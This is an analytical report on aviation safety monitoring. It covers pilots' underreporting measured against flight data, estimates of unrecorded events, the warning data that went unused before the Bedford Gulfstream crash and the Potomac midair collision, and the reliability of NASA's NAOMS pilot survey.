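A chi-square test can check whether a gap this large is likely to be chance. If both fleets had reported at the overall rate of 10.75%, there would have been about 325.5 short-haul reports and 72.5 long-haul reports. The real numbers differ from these by 34.5. The numbers of unreported events differ by the same amount from their expected values of 2,702.5 and 601.5. The test squares this difference, divides it by each of the four expected counts and adds the results:

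34.5² × (1/325.5 + 1/72.5 + 1/2,702.5 + 1/601.5) ≈ 22.5

A table with two rows and two columns has one degree of freedom, because once the totals are fixed, one count determines the other three. With one degree of freedom, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 22.5 about twice in a million. The paper instead gives a value of 0.014 with two degrees of freedom. The standard calculation reproduces the paper's result for the four event types, so the fleet result is probably a mistake rather than the product of a different test. The related conclusion that neither fleet's reporting rate changed significantly over the two years still holds after the recheck.

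The test assumes that events are independent, but one bad approach can set off several events, and a single report may cover them all. This makes large chance differences more likely. However, the value is almost six times the usual threshold, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Long-haul flights may have had more of the kinds of event that pilots tend to report, so the gap doesn't show that long-haul pilots are more honest, either. An auditor could check this by comparing the fleets one event type at a time.

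### Following trends through the pandemic

The airline's flying fell sharply during the study, which makes it possible to see how well reports follow changes in the number of events. The researchers divided the two years into three eight-month periods. The rates in this table are their counts of events and reports, excluding go-arounds, divided by the number of flights.

| | June 2019–January 2020 | February–September 2020 | October 2020–May 2021 |
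|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82,819 | 26,128 | 14,193 |
| All recorded events per 10,000 flights | 273 | 397 | 285 |
| Reports of these events per 10,000 flights | 29 | 41 | 37 |
| Loss-of-control events per 10,000 flights | 70 | 100 | 41 |
| Reports of loss-of-control events per 10,000 flights | 9 | 20 | 15 |

When the pandemic began, events per flight rose by 45% and reports per flight by 40%. An airline relying only on pilots' reports would have underestimated the number of events about tenfold, but it would have noticed that they were becoming more common. Reports can show a trend even when most events go unreported, as long as the share reported stays steady.

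For loss of control, the reporting rate rose from 13% in the first period to 36% in the last. Over the same time, recorded events per flight fell by 41% while reports per flight rose by 61%, so someone who saw only the reports would have thought the problem was getting worse. The last period has only 21 of these reports, so the increase in reports per flight could be partly chance, but the fall in recorded events and the higher reporting rate are much clearer.

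Nichanian and colleagues interpret the combination of more reporting and lower severity as resilience, in which the airline introduced training and other measures and pilots learned to recognize the new threats. They reach the same conclusion about terrain events, but the final reporting rate for those events, 31%, is based on only nine reports.

They also combine frequency and severity in one indicator by multiplying the number of events in a month by the square of their average severity. For example, a month with 20 events and an average severity of 50 scores 50,000, while a month with ten events and an average severity of 80 scores 64,000 and so counts as worse. The indicator tended to fall between the second and third periods.

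Li, Nichanian and colleagues (*What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?*, 2023) also found that severity rose at the start of the pandemic, but the increase did not continue in the third period. They too credit pilots and the airline's safety management system. This explanation is plausible, but both papers use data from the same airline, and neither compares it with an airline that took different measures. Changes in routes, traffic or weather could also have contributed.

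### Why pilots do not report

Pilots may leave an event unreported without meaning to conceal it. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* suggests that they may not have known they had set off an event, or may have known what had happened but not thought it worth reporting.

Both explanations fit the runway events. A crew that gets too close to the ground or another aircraft may hear an alarm, but Nichanian and colleagues note that runway events come with fewer warnings. These events also happen during takeoff and landing, when pilots are busiest. A captain concentrating on the runway may not realize that he touched down 200 meters later than usual.

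Pilots' own accounts suggest that failure to notice events only partly explains the missing reports. In *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015) asked 86 airline pilots how many events they had experienced in 35 areas and how often they had reported them. They found very high rates of underreporting in most areas. The pilots remembered these events, so they must have noticed them. Memory is a poor basis for exact rates, but pilots who reported nearly everything they noticed would probably not recall so many unreported events.

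Pilots also seem more willing to report problems they did not cause. Earlier research cited by Nichanian and colleagues found that pilots are more likely to report problems with weather, procedures or equipment than their own errors, perhaps to protect themselves, and more likely to report events they consider high-risk. The high rate for collision events would fit a reluctance to report their own errors, since another aircraft is always involved, but those events also trigger alarms and must be reported. The airline's data can't separate these effects.

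*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, found that the number of reports depended on the type of error that caused the incident. It also found that airlines had too few opportunities to learn, particularly from incidents caused by poor decisions. A captain who knew he was too fast and landed anyway has to explain his choice rather than describe a slip such as misreading his speed.

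Trust probably helps, though it does not solve the problem. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared them with pilots in an earlier Australian study:

| | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who trust their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Pilots who said they had failed to report, or had underreported, safety information | 33% | 53% |

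The group with more trust withheld less, as one would expect if just culture works. But European and Australian pilots differ in other ways too, and a third of the European pilots still said they had held something back. That figure is consistent with the Cranfield study, in which pilots left 89% of events unreported, because the survey counted pilots rather than events, and pilots couldn't say they had withheld events they never noticed.

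Even a pilot who trusts the airline may decide that reporting is pointless. Antonio Cortés, a human factors specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, thinks professionalism and trust in just culture are important, but less so than the belief that a report will achieve something.

These explanations call for different responses. If pilots don't notice events, the airline can show them their own flight data. If they notice but see no point in reporting, it can tell them which reports led to changes, or run a campaign about the events it most wants to hear about, as Nichanian and colleagues suggest. If they are afraid, neither response will help much. To find out which problem it has, an airline could have its gatekeeper ask the crews involved in 50 unreported events whether they had noticed anything at the time, and the auditor would need only the totals.

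### What a matched report can add

The Cranfield researchers knew whether a report existed but could not read it. A pilot who landed too fast might have written two pages explaining why or one line about a gust of wind, and either would count as a report. The 10.75% is therefore the rate at which pilots filed reports, which doesn't show how often the airline learned what had happened.

Some reports may even be misleading. *The Normalisation of Deception* (Montgomery, 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, examined commercial pilots in Europe with insecure or unusual forms of employment. It describes pilots who manipulate their reports to fit in with their organization. The thesis is based on pilots' stories, so it can't show how common this is. But a manipulated report would still count as a success in a matching exercise.

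An airline would learn more by reading its pilots' reports alongside the recorded flight data. *Towards more integrated safety management tools for airlines* used a small set of data from one airline to show that analysts can link the human factors in crew reports to deviations in flight data. For example, an airline might find that crews who mention a rushed briefing also tend to descend late. The study tested feasibility, so it doesn't show whether such links hold across an airline or whether finding them makes flights safer.

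Flight data may also contain some evidence of the crew's condition. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* states that fatigue and workload are difficult but not impossible to detect in a recorded event. It cites Lager and Melin (2022), a feasibility study on using flight data and incident reports together at an airline. An analyst who already has a report of fatigue would at least know which flights to examine.

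The practical obstacle is confidentiality. EOFDM's *Breaking the silos*, guidance from a European forum on flight data monitoring, discusses a potential conflict between keeping flight data confidential and using it more widely for safety. The Cranfield researchers avoided most of this conflict because they needed only a yes or no for each event. A gatekeeper's marks would give an auditor the same information.

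### Estimating the events that both sources missed

Some events may be in neither the reports nor the recordings. A method ecologists use to count animals gives a rough estimate of the total number of events. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

An airline can treat its flight data and its pilots' reports as the two catches. Call the number of events in the flight data n₁, the number in pilots' reports n₂ and the number in both m. The software found m of the n₂ events that pilots reported. If it is equally good at finding the events that pilots did not report, it found the same share of all N events:

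n₁ / N = m / n₂, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the invented airline has recorders on only part of its fleet. In one year its software finds 100 unstable approaches, its pilots report 50, and 20 are in both sources. The software therefore found 40% of the approaches that pilots reported. If its 100 events are also 40% of all unstable approaches, there were 250. The two sources together contain 130 different events, so the other 120 would be in neither.

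The airline has to define an unstable approach without referring to either source. If it counted only approaches that its software flagged, the software would find all of them by definition, leaving nothing to estimate.

The formula also assumes that an event in one source is no more likely to be in the other. This is often false because software detects serious events more easily and pilots are more likely to report them. In the next example, the true number of events is 500. The software finds 80% of the serious events and 20% of the minor ones, while pilots report 50% of the serious events and 5% of the minor ones.

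| | Serious events | Minor events | All events together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by software (n₁) | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Reported by pilots (n₂) | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| In both (m) | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Estimate (n₁ × n₂ / m) | 100 | 400 | about 255 |

The combined estimate is only about half the true number because it applies the software's detection rate for pilot-reported events to all events. The software found 160 of all 500 events, or 32%, but 44 of the 70 that pilots reported, or 63%. The rate was higher for reported events because most of them were serious, and the software is good at finding serious events.

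Estimating the serious and minor events separately gives the right answer here, but it may not with real data. The estimate for minor events depends on only four matches; with three it would be 533, and with five it would be 320. Real events within each group also vary in severity, so some of the original error would remain.

Late reports that the gatekeeper requested would add matches and lower the estimate, so the airline has to leave them out here too. If analysts miss that a report and a recording describe the same approach, the estimate will be too high. The formula also cannot estimate the number of events of a kind that software can never detect, such as arguments in the cockpit.

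The formula can't be applied to the Cranfield data, because the researchers counted only reports that matched a recorded event. They give n₁ as 3,702 and m as 398, but not n₂. The airline could find n₂ by counting all its pilots' reports of the same kinds of event, including those with no match in the flight data. Its estimate would probably still be too low, because its pilots reported the most severe events most often and its software flags only deviations large enough to cross a limit.

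## Two crashes that followed unused warning data

Matching reports with recordings is useful only if somebody reads the recordings and acts on them. Before two fatal crashes in the United States, existing data showed the danger. At Bedford, Massachusetts, a business jet's recorder held evidence of its crew's bad habit, but the operator had no program for reading the data. Near Washington, the FAA had years of data on close encounters between airplanes and helicopters but did not act on the data.

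### The skipped check at Bedford

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV ran off the end of the runway at Bedford while trying to take off, went into a ravine and burned. All seven people aboard died. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the crew had left on the gust lock, which holds the rudder, elevators and ailerons still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. The pilots should have released it before starting the engines. They also skipped the check of moving each control fully in both directions, which would have revealed the mistake.

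The skipped check was one of several causes. The lock should have kept the throttles almost closed, but on the G-IV it let them move three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended, enough for the jet to reach takeoff speed. The captain then found he could not raise the nose and said seven times that the lock was on. The crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had braked and cut power at the same time within about 11 seconds of his first remark, but they reacted too late.

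The aircraft carried a quick access recorder, the kind that airlines use for flight data monitoring. After the crash, the NTSB read the recorder and found that the crew had not done a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

The operator had one aircraft, two pilots and a flight attendant. One of the two pilots was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures. The pair had flown together for 85% of the aircraft's hours in 2013 and all of them in 2014. The NTSB thinks they probably drifted into skipping the check because it never turned up a problem and began to seem unimportant. Pilots at a large airline keep flying with new colleagues, who might notice a skipped check, but this crew had not flown the jet with an outsider for more than a year.

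A contract pilot who had flown with the captain a few times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete check before every flight. The captain may have stopped doing complete checks after that, or he may have been more careful with a stranger in the cockpit. If he was more careful with strangers, an auditor sitting behind him would have seen a complete check too.

### What the auditors examined

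The operator had passed two outside audits under the International Standard for Business Aircraft Operations (IS-BAO), a voluntary code roughly equivalent to IOSA for business jets. It passed stage 1 (a basic SMS) in July 2010 and stage 2 ("demonstration of effective SMS") in May 2012.

The 2012 audit found that the operator's checklists matched the manufacturer's manual and that the pilots' annual simulator tests covered proper checklist use. The auditors did not observe a flight because the operator had none scheduled during the audit. The NTSB doubts that observing one would have revealed how often the crew skipped steps.

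The operator's paperwork was also in good order. Its manual required crews to complete every checklist, and a letter from the owners warned that willful disregard of procedures could lead to dismissal. Staff could score the risk of each flight based on the pilots' experience, the conditions and the equipment, but not on whether the pilots did their checks. The accident flight was low risk by that method.

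The recording doesn't show what the crew did at the time of the second audit in 2012, so it would be unfair to say that checking it would have exposed them then. Over its life the aircraft had averaged 1.8 hours per flight, so 175 flights would cover about 315 hours and go back only to around the middle of 2013. But the chief pilot was reportedly preparing for a third audit when he died. If that auditor had picked three recent flights at random from the recorder, at least one would almost certainly have lacked a complete check.

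The NTSB recommended that IS-BAO auditors verify whether operators follow best practice for checklists, in which one pilot reads out each item, the crew verifies it and the other pilot answers aloud. It did not recommend that auditors read flight recordings, which is a little odd because the recording had exposed the habit. An auditor could meet the recommendation by reading a manual and watching one flight on which both pilots knew they were being observed.

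### How common the skipped check was

The NTSB also asked the business aviation trade association, NBAA, to use existing flight data to find out how often other crews skipped the check. NBAA's report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*, covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015.

For each flight, analysts looked at whether every control surface the manufacturer wanted checked had moved fully in both directions before takeoff. They allowed for sensor errors and small differences in how mechanics had adjusted the controls. They counted a check as partial if at least one surface passed and at least one did not.

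| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |

Crews therefore failed to do a complete check on 17.66% of flights. The Bedford crew's 98% was far above that average, but other crews had the same habit. The true rate for business aviation may be higher, because only about 1% of operators had a flight data monitoring program at the time, and those that volunteer for one are probably more careful than the rest.

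The crash seems to have changed little. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the crash and 1.47% after, a drop that NBAA suggests may have been a reaction to the news. But the monthly share had peaked at 6.29% in January 2013, long before the crash, so part of the drop may have come earlier. By December 2015 the monthly share was back up to 2.03%. The combined rate of partial and missing checks was 17.66% up to the release of the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after.

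### Why the study could not explain the habit

Flight data show that the rudder did not move, but not why. The pilots may have forgotten, been in a hurry, or believed that a smaller movement was enough. The analysts could not ask them because the operators' programs had removed the pilots' identities from the data.

The overall rate also doesn't show how the problem was distributed. If 100 crews each fly 100 times, a rate of 18% could mean that 18 crews never do a complete check and the rest always do, or that every crew skips part of the check on 18 flights. In the first case, operators need to find a few crews like the one at Bedford. In the second, the procedure itself may be awkward or easy to misread.

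The analysts knew how many aircraft were in the data, so they could presumably have published a rate of skipped checks for each one without breaking anonymity, using numbers instead of names. Those rates would have shown whether a few aircraft accounted for most of the skipped checks, but not why crews skipped them.

NBAA nevertheless blamed complacency and a lack of discipline. That may well be right for some crews, but the study has no evidence about motives. Its team noticed that manufacturers describe the check differently, so some pilots may have thought they were complying.

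### The collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that passed beneath the approach to that runway.

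The route's maximum altitude near the airport was 200 feet. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. No procedure kept the two aircraft apart. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to say that they could see the airplane and would avoid it. On the night of the crash, the helicopter was above its limit, and the instructor pilot reported the airplane in sight without positively identifying it.

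The FAA regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization, which has its own SMS. After the crash, the NTSB set up a group to find out what data had existed and who could see them.

| Record | Who held it | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data from ARIA, a tool that rates encounters by risk | FAA and ASIAS, a program that pools safety data from airlines and others | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 and 200 feet |
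| Radar data from PDARS, a system used mainly to study efficiency | FAA | January 2018–February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes |
| Airlines' flight data | Airlines and ASIAS | 2021–2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 commands to climb or descend, all caused by helicopters |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Airlines and ASIAS | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports |
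| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA and ASIAS | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 close calls among 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and ASIAS | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports |
| Reports to NASA | Public | 1988–2024 | 33 close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | October 2019–February 2025 | 24 reports, none from near the airport |

The rows can't be added together, because one encounter may appear in several of them. Pilots filed 85 reports and radar showed 85 very close encounters, but the equal totals are a coincidence. Nobody matched the two sets, so the reporting rate is unknown.

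Most of the 15,214 encounters, about 13 a day, were probably routine. Radar doesn't show whether the helicopter pilot had the airplane in sight and was passing it as agreed.

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists an average of 15 commands to climb or descend per month near the airport as a sign of collision risk. This figure needs the same caution, because analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases behind it. Of those 123 aircraft, 56 were helicopters, nearly all flown by police or medical operators. Some of the remaining alarms did not involve helicopters.

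### What pilots, controllers and auditors had reported

In April 2024, an airline captain reported to NASA that his collision alarm had gone off during an approach, apparently because of a helicopter about 300 feet below. Controllers had not warned him, and he asked for better separation from helicopters along the river. Another pilot had changed course at about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter flying at 800 feet where the limit was 200. Controllers said it was difficult to handle helicopters and airplanes at the same time, which one controller was doing on the night of the crash.

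The reporting rules for airline pilots also had a gap. PSA required a report when the alarm system commanded a climb or descent, but not when it only announced traffic. The system gives no such commands below 900 feet, to avoid nuisance alarms during landing, so PSA's rule required no reports at the height where Route 4 passed under the approach.

After a near collision between a regional jet and a military helicopter in 2013, some controllers formed a working group that proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members told the NTSB that they raised the idea again over the years, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. No written record of the proposals or any replies survives, so this account relies on the members' memories.

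In its next attempt, which is better documented, the group used encounters that ARIA had flagged to propose marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023 and turned it down because the hotspot symbol is for dangerous places on the ground.

The FAA's auditors had also seen problems at the tower. In June 2022 a team found 33 items out of compliance by its second day, and one veteran member had never seen so many. The team and the tower's managers suspended the audit and switched to a self-evaluation to help the tower recover. The veteran member worked with the tower for about nine months and told its manager he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes. In June 2023 another team saw many helicopters pass close to arriving airplanes without controllers telling either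 pilot about the other. In November 2024 auditors heard controllers assure airline pilots that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's pilot had said so.

These audits mostly tested how controllers worked, such as whether they used the right words and gave the right warnings. Even if the tower had corrected every item, Route 4 would still have run 75 feet below the approach. A request for documents might have led auditors to examine the route, because FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter chart and the agency could not give the NTSB a record of any such review. But regional directors were responsible for those reviews, so a team auditing the tower probably had no reason to ask.

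### Why the FAA's safety management system did not act

The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not easily tell whether encounters were increasing or compare one airport with another. It had the PDARS radar data but had never used them to count close encounters or helicopters above their altitude limits.

ARIA was supposed to find risky encounters automatically, and it flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules. They classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. If a controller had properly approved visual separation, the reviewer had no violation to record, no matter how often similar encounters occurred. "The pattern was missed," said Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on the safety data, according to the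 Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

In 2022, the FAA introduced a process for looking at such encounters together, but withdrew it for revision after three months. In January 2026, the agency was still using the process only in limited areas and had no date for adopting it nationwide.

The FAA's national monitoring did not single out the airport either. It combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid patterns specific to helicopters. Washington looked better than average, with 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide, but this indicator could not register conflicts below 900 feet. Milder traffic alerts do sound below that height, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for their monitoring programs.

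Other organizations saw even less of the data. PSA had an SMS under Part 5 and reviewed its own pilots' reports and flight data, but it had no access to either radar system. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Radar later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators were also mostly unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out.

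Fear may have kept some reports out of the system, though nobody knows how many. A former quality control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that aircraft often came closer than the rules allowed and that staff mostly did not report it. She said that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust", but the NTSB sided with the critics.

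The FAA already had a specific warning in the hotspot proposal, so more reports might not have helped. The charting office answered a question about chart symbols, but no one seems to have been required to address the collision risk. An airline that rejects a recommendation from its ASAP committee must at least have the reason on record. A similar record at the FAA would have given an auditor somewhere to start.

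### What the FAA changed

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, and later eliminated the whole route. It also stopped using runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. Vasile reports in *NTSB Blames ‘Systemic Failures’ For Deadly D.C. Collision* that an interim rule now keeps helicopters out of some areas around the airport.

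In February 2025 the FAA cut good-weather arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 30 an hour. In 2023 the approach controllers had asked for a cut to 32. The tower's operations manager told the NTSB that district managers had called that request "too political".

The FAA also began using its radar data as it could have done earlier. By April 2025 it had analyzed close encounters along helicopter routes at other airports and proposed corrections. It left Washington for a separate review, which the NTSB believed was still unfinished in January 2026. An audit of all helicopter charts followed in November 2025, and the FAA set itself a deadline of 29 October 2026 to correct them. In December 2025 it announced that a single SMS would cover the whole agency.

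NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for insufficient analysis and for not acting on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. A single SMS could help with the analysis, but a larger organization can ignore a tower's proposal just as easily. The NTSB addressed the problem of ignored warnings more directly by asking the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit whether control towers share safety data with everyone who flies nearby, and by asking the department to have an independent panel review the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture.

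### Different failures need different audits

Before the Bedford crash, no one had read the aircraft's recorded data. An auditor could have asked what the aircraft recorded and looked at a few flights, perhaps in an afternoon. The finding would have been clear because the manufacturer's checklist required the check.

FAA staff had reviewed hundreds of encounters at Washington, and the controllers had even identified the right location, but this was not enough to prevent the crash. An auditor would have needed to ask who was responsible for counting the encounters, how many would make the FAA act, and who could overrule the tower when it asked for a change. She might have struggled to write a finding, because the FAA had no standard for how many close encounters were too many. She could have recorded the missing chart reviews as a finding and the encounters as a concern.

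### Guarding against hindsight

The right warnings are easy to pick out once the place of the collision is known. In 2024, an analyst would have seen 113 airports with a higher rate of commands to climb or descend than Washington. Only about one in 190 of the ASAP reports related to the airport concerned a close call with a helicopter. PSA was already watching the airport closely, but for problems on the ground, such as aircraft entering runways by mistake.

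The NTSB gives no equivalent counts of close encounters with helicopters at other airports, so it is unclear how Washington compared. The FAA's later work suggests that other places had problems too, since the list of charts to update includes those for Los Angeles, New York, Chicago, Houston and several other areas. Some of the data from those areas might have looked just as alarming if the collision had happened there.

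Still, part of the case against Route 4 doesn't depend on hindsight. The Army's standard allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude, which is more than the 75 feet between the route's limit and the normal approach path. Anyone with the chart and that standard could have worked this out without radar data. The controllers' proposal is also strong evidence, because they named only three places and did so before the crash. The country had nine helicopter charts. If controllers had proposed three hotspots for each, the FAA would have had 27 places to examine, a manageable number.

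The lack of collisions in the 85 closest encounters was also not enough to show that the route was safe. When something has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible chance per trial at about 3/n. Based on those encounters alone, the chance of a collision in each one could have been as high as 3/85, or 3.5%. At 26 such encounters a year, that would mean almost one collision a year. The real risk was surely much lower, since the airport had gone far longer than a year without a collision.

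The Bedford data raise a similar problem. A skipped check does no harm unless something is wrong with the controls, so nearly all of the 25,381 flights with a partial or missing check must have ended normally. An alarm for each one would have gone off about 700 times a month across the 379 aircraft. A better rule might flag only aircraft that made more than half of their last 50 flights without a complete check. It would have flagged the Bedford jet by a wide margin. The number of other aircraft it would have flagged is unknown, because NBAA did not publish rates for individual aircraft.

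The FAA could test a rule for close encounters by running it on old radar data from every airport with charted helicopter routes. If the rule flagged five places, staff could investigate them all, but if it flagged 200, they would soon stop paying attention. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let outsiders run the same test.

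## Pilot surveys and cockpit observation as substitutes for recordings

Running a rule on old radar data works only if radar recorded the event. Many unsafe events leave no usable recording, because the aircraft has no suitable recorder or because the event was something like a misheard instruction. Voluntary reports can't make up for the missing recordings because, as the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out, they don't give a valid rate. Aviation has also tried asking randomly chosen pilots about their recent flights and putting a trained observer in the cockpit.

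### Asking a random sample of pilots

NASA created the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) to find out how often unsafe events happened and whether they were becoming more common. Its interviewers completed 26,170 telephone interviews with airline pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, according to the survey team's account, *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (Connors, Mauro and Statler, 2012).

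The interviewer first asked how many hours and flights the pilot had flown in a set recall period, usually the last 60 days. She then read a long list of events and asked how often each had happened on an aircraft with the pilot in the crew. Pooled across pilots, the answers give a rate for each event. If 1,000 pilots flew 40,000 flights and remember 20 hard landings, the rate is 0.5 per 1,000 flights. The questions let pilots report an event without saying who caused it, and NASA kept no link between names and answers.

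The team chose phone interviews over mailed questionnaires after a trial. Pilots interviewed by phone spent 29 minutes answering, compared with 17 for those who filled in the questionnaire, and they recalled more events per hour flown. A phone interview cost $85 and a mailed questionnaire $67. A later online version had a much lower response rate, with only 128 of 1,000 invited pilots completing it, although NASA also sent them fewer reminders.

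NASA completed interviews with 81% of the pilots it located and found eligible. That rate is very high for a survey, but it excludes the 24% of selected pilots whom NASA could not locate. If those pilots were as likely to be eligible as the rest, NASA interviewed about 62% of the eligible pilots it selected (0.76 × 0.81).

The sample also overrepresented large aircraft. NASA took names from a public FAA register that does not show who currently flies for an airline. To avoid wasted calls, it selected only pilots with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer certificate. This favored senior pilots of large aircraft. Small airliners accounted for 35% to 45% of US airline flights in those years but only about 10% of the flights in the survey.

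### How far back pilots remember

A longer recall period collects more events per interview, but pilots forget more of them. In a small experiment that compared pilots' memories with their flight logs, pilots could accurately recall their number of landings for about a week. Pilots asked about the past 60 days remembered 27% fewer events per flight than those asked about the past 30 days, and those asked about the past 90 days remembered 41% fewer.

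NASA chose a 60-day recall period as a compromise. Over 60 days, pilots recalled about 63% as many events per flight as they did over seven days. Dividing every rate by 0.63 would correct for this only if pilots forgot all types of events equally, but they probably remember an engine failure for longer than a small altitude error.

Interviewers generally asked about the mildest events in each group first, because recalling a vivid event makes it harder to recall ordinary ones afterward.

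### What the answers showed

Pilots recalled enough events to measure trends for 43 of the 91 questions with numerical answers. Over three years, the event rate fell for 14 of these questions, rose for two and showed no significant trend for 27. Takeoffs begun while another aircraft was on the runway, for example, averaged 0.33 per 1,000 flights and became less common. Precise estimates for every question would have required as many as 65,000 interviews a year, about nine times as many as NASA carried out.

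Some results suggest that the survey measured something real. Bird strikes peaked in summer and fall and were lowest in winter. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the FAA restricted access to the cockpit, pilots reported leaving it to deal with disruptive passengers much less often.

The survey also covered a problem much like the captain's fast approach. Pilots said that controllers changed their runway, altitude or speed within 10 miles of the airport on about 6% of approaches. They accepted 32,054 of these changes, and 1,205 of the resulting approaches (3.8%) were unstable. Flight data might show the unstable approaches but would not contain the controllers' instructions. The survey has no matching figure for approaches without a late change, so it can't show how many of the 1,205 would have been unstable anyway.

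### Four times the official number of engine failures

The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that the survey's results, taken at face value, implied that engine failures were four times as common as FAA databases showed. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, treated this as a reason to doubt the survey, but it could equally mean that the FAA was missing three out of four failures.

The National Research Council offers a third explanation, that pilots and the FAA were counting different things. A pilot who sees an engine lose power may call it an engine failure, but mechanics may later find that the engine was sound and an accessory or its electronic control had failed. Pilots rarely see that analysis, so they would count more engine failures than the FAA even if everybody reported honestly.

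A few extreme answers also raised the total. In the public data, 82 pilots reported 132 total engine failures, but one pilot reported 30 of them and another reported ten. Without those two pilots, the total falls by 30%. If the comparison with the FAA used the same answers, excluding the two pilots would still leave the survey's rate at almost three times the official one, so the extreme answers explain only part of the gap.

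Nobody settled the question, and *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that NASA's data had never been fully analyzed or benchmarked against other sources. The promise of anonymity made checking harder, because nobody could go back to the 82 pilots and look up their flights. Interviewers could have asked a follow-up question, such as whether mechanics had replaced the engine.

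### The National Academies' criticisms and the team's answer

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the survey at NASA's request. Its report, *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, is especially critical of implausible answers. One pilot who had flown fewer than 14 flights in the recall period was recorded as landing without clearance 303 times. That pilot and three others accounted for 67% of all such landings in the data. Many pilots also rounded their answers to multiples of five, and the council thought NASA should have asked them to use their logbooks.

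The council's table of extreme answers also has errors. It lists 33 pilots who went off the edge of a runway a total of 350 times, with 11 of them accounting for 338. That leaves 12 events for the other 22 pilots, which is impossible because each reported at least one. The figures for landings without clearance do add up, though, and they are enough to support the point.

The questions also had problems. NASA asked about hard landings without defining them, and the pilots on the review committee could not agree on what the term meant. It asked whether another aircraft had come within 500 feet, a distance pilots can't judge accurately in a sudden encounter. Pilots who flew several types of aircraft could not say which one an event had happened on. The council advised against using the public data for rates or trends.

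In their later account, Connors and colleagues stress that the survey was an experiment in measuring changes over time, not absolute levels of safety. They removed extreme answers and found that the trends barely moved. For evasive maneuvers to avoid a collision, they deleted 42 answers, or 0.23% of the total, whose average rate was more than 63 times that of the rest. The estimated quarterly trend went from −0.014 to −0.018, making the decline more than 25% steeper. Those 42 answers also made up about an eighth of the average rate, so the estimated level was sensitive to them.

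To check whether its lopsided sample had distorted the trends, the team also compared it with 402 airline pilots who did not meet the selection criteria. The trends differed on only five of the 43 questions, which suggests little distortion, though 402 pilots are too few to reveal small differences.

The two sides judged slightly different data. To protect pilots' identities, NASA grouped the public data by year and put flight hours into broad bands, while the team had the full answers. The National Research Council accepts that a constant bias does less harm to a trend than to a rate. The survey's trends therefore seem good enough to suggest what to investigate, but its rates are too uncertain to show that an official count is wrong. Better data cleaning would not fix this, because it can't recover what each pilot meant by a hard landing.

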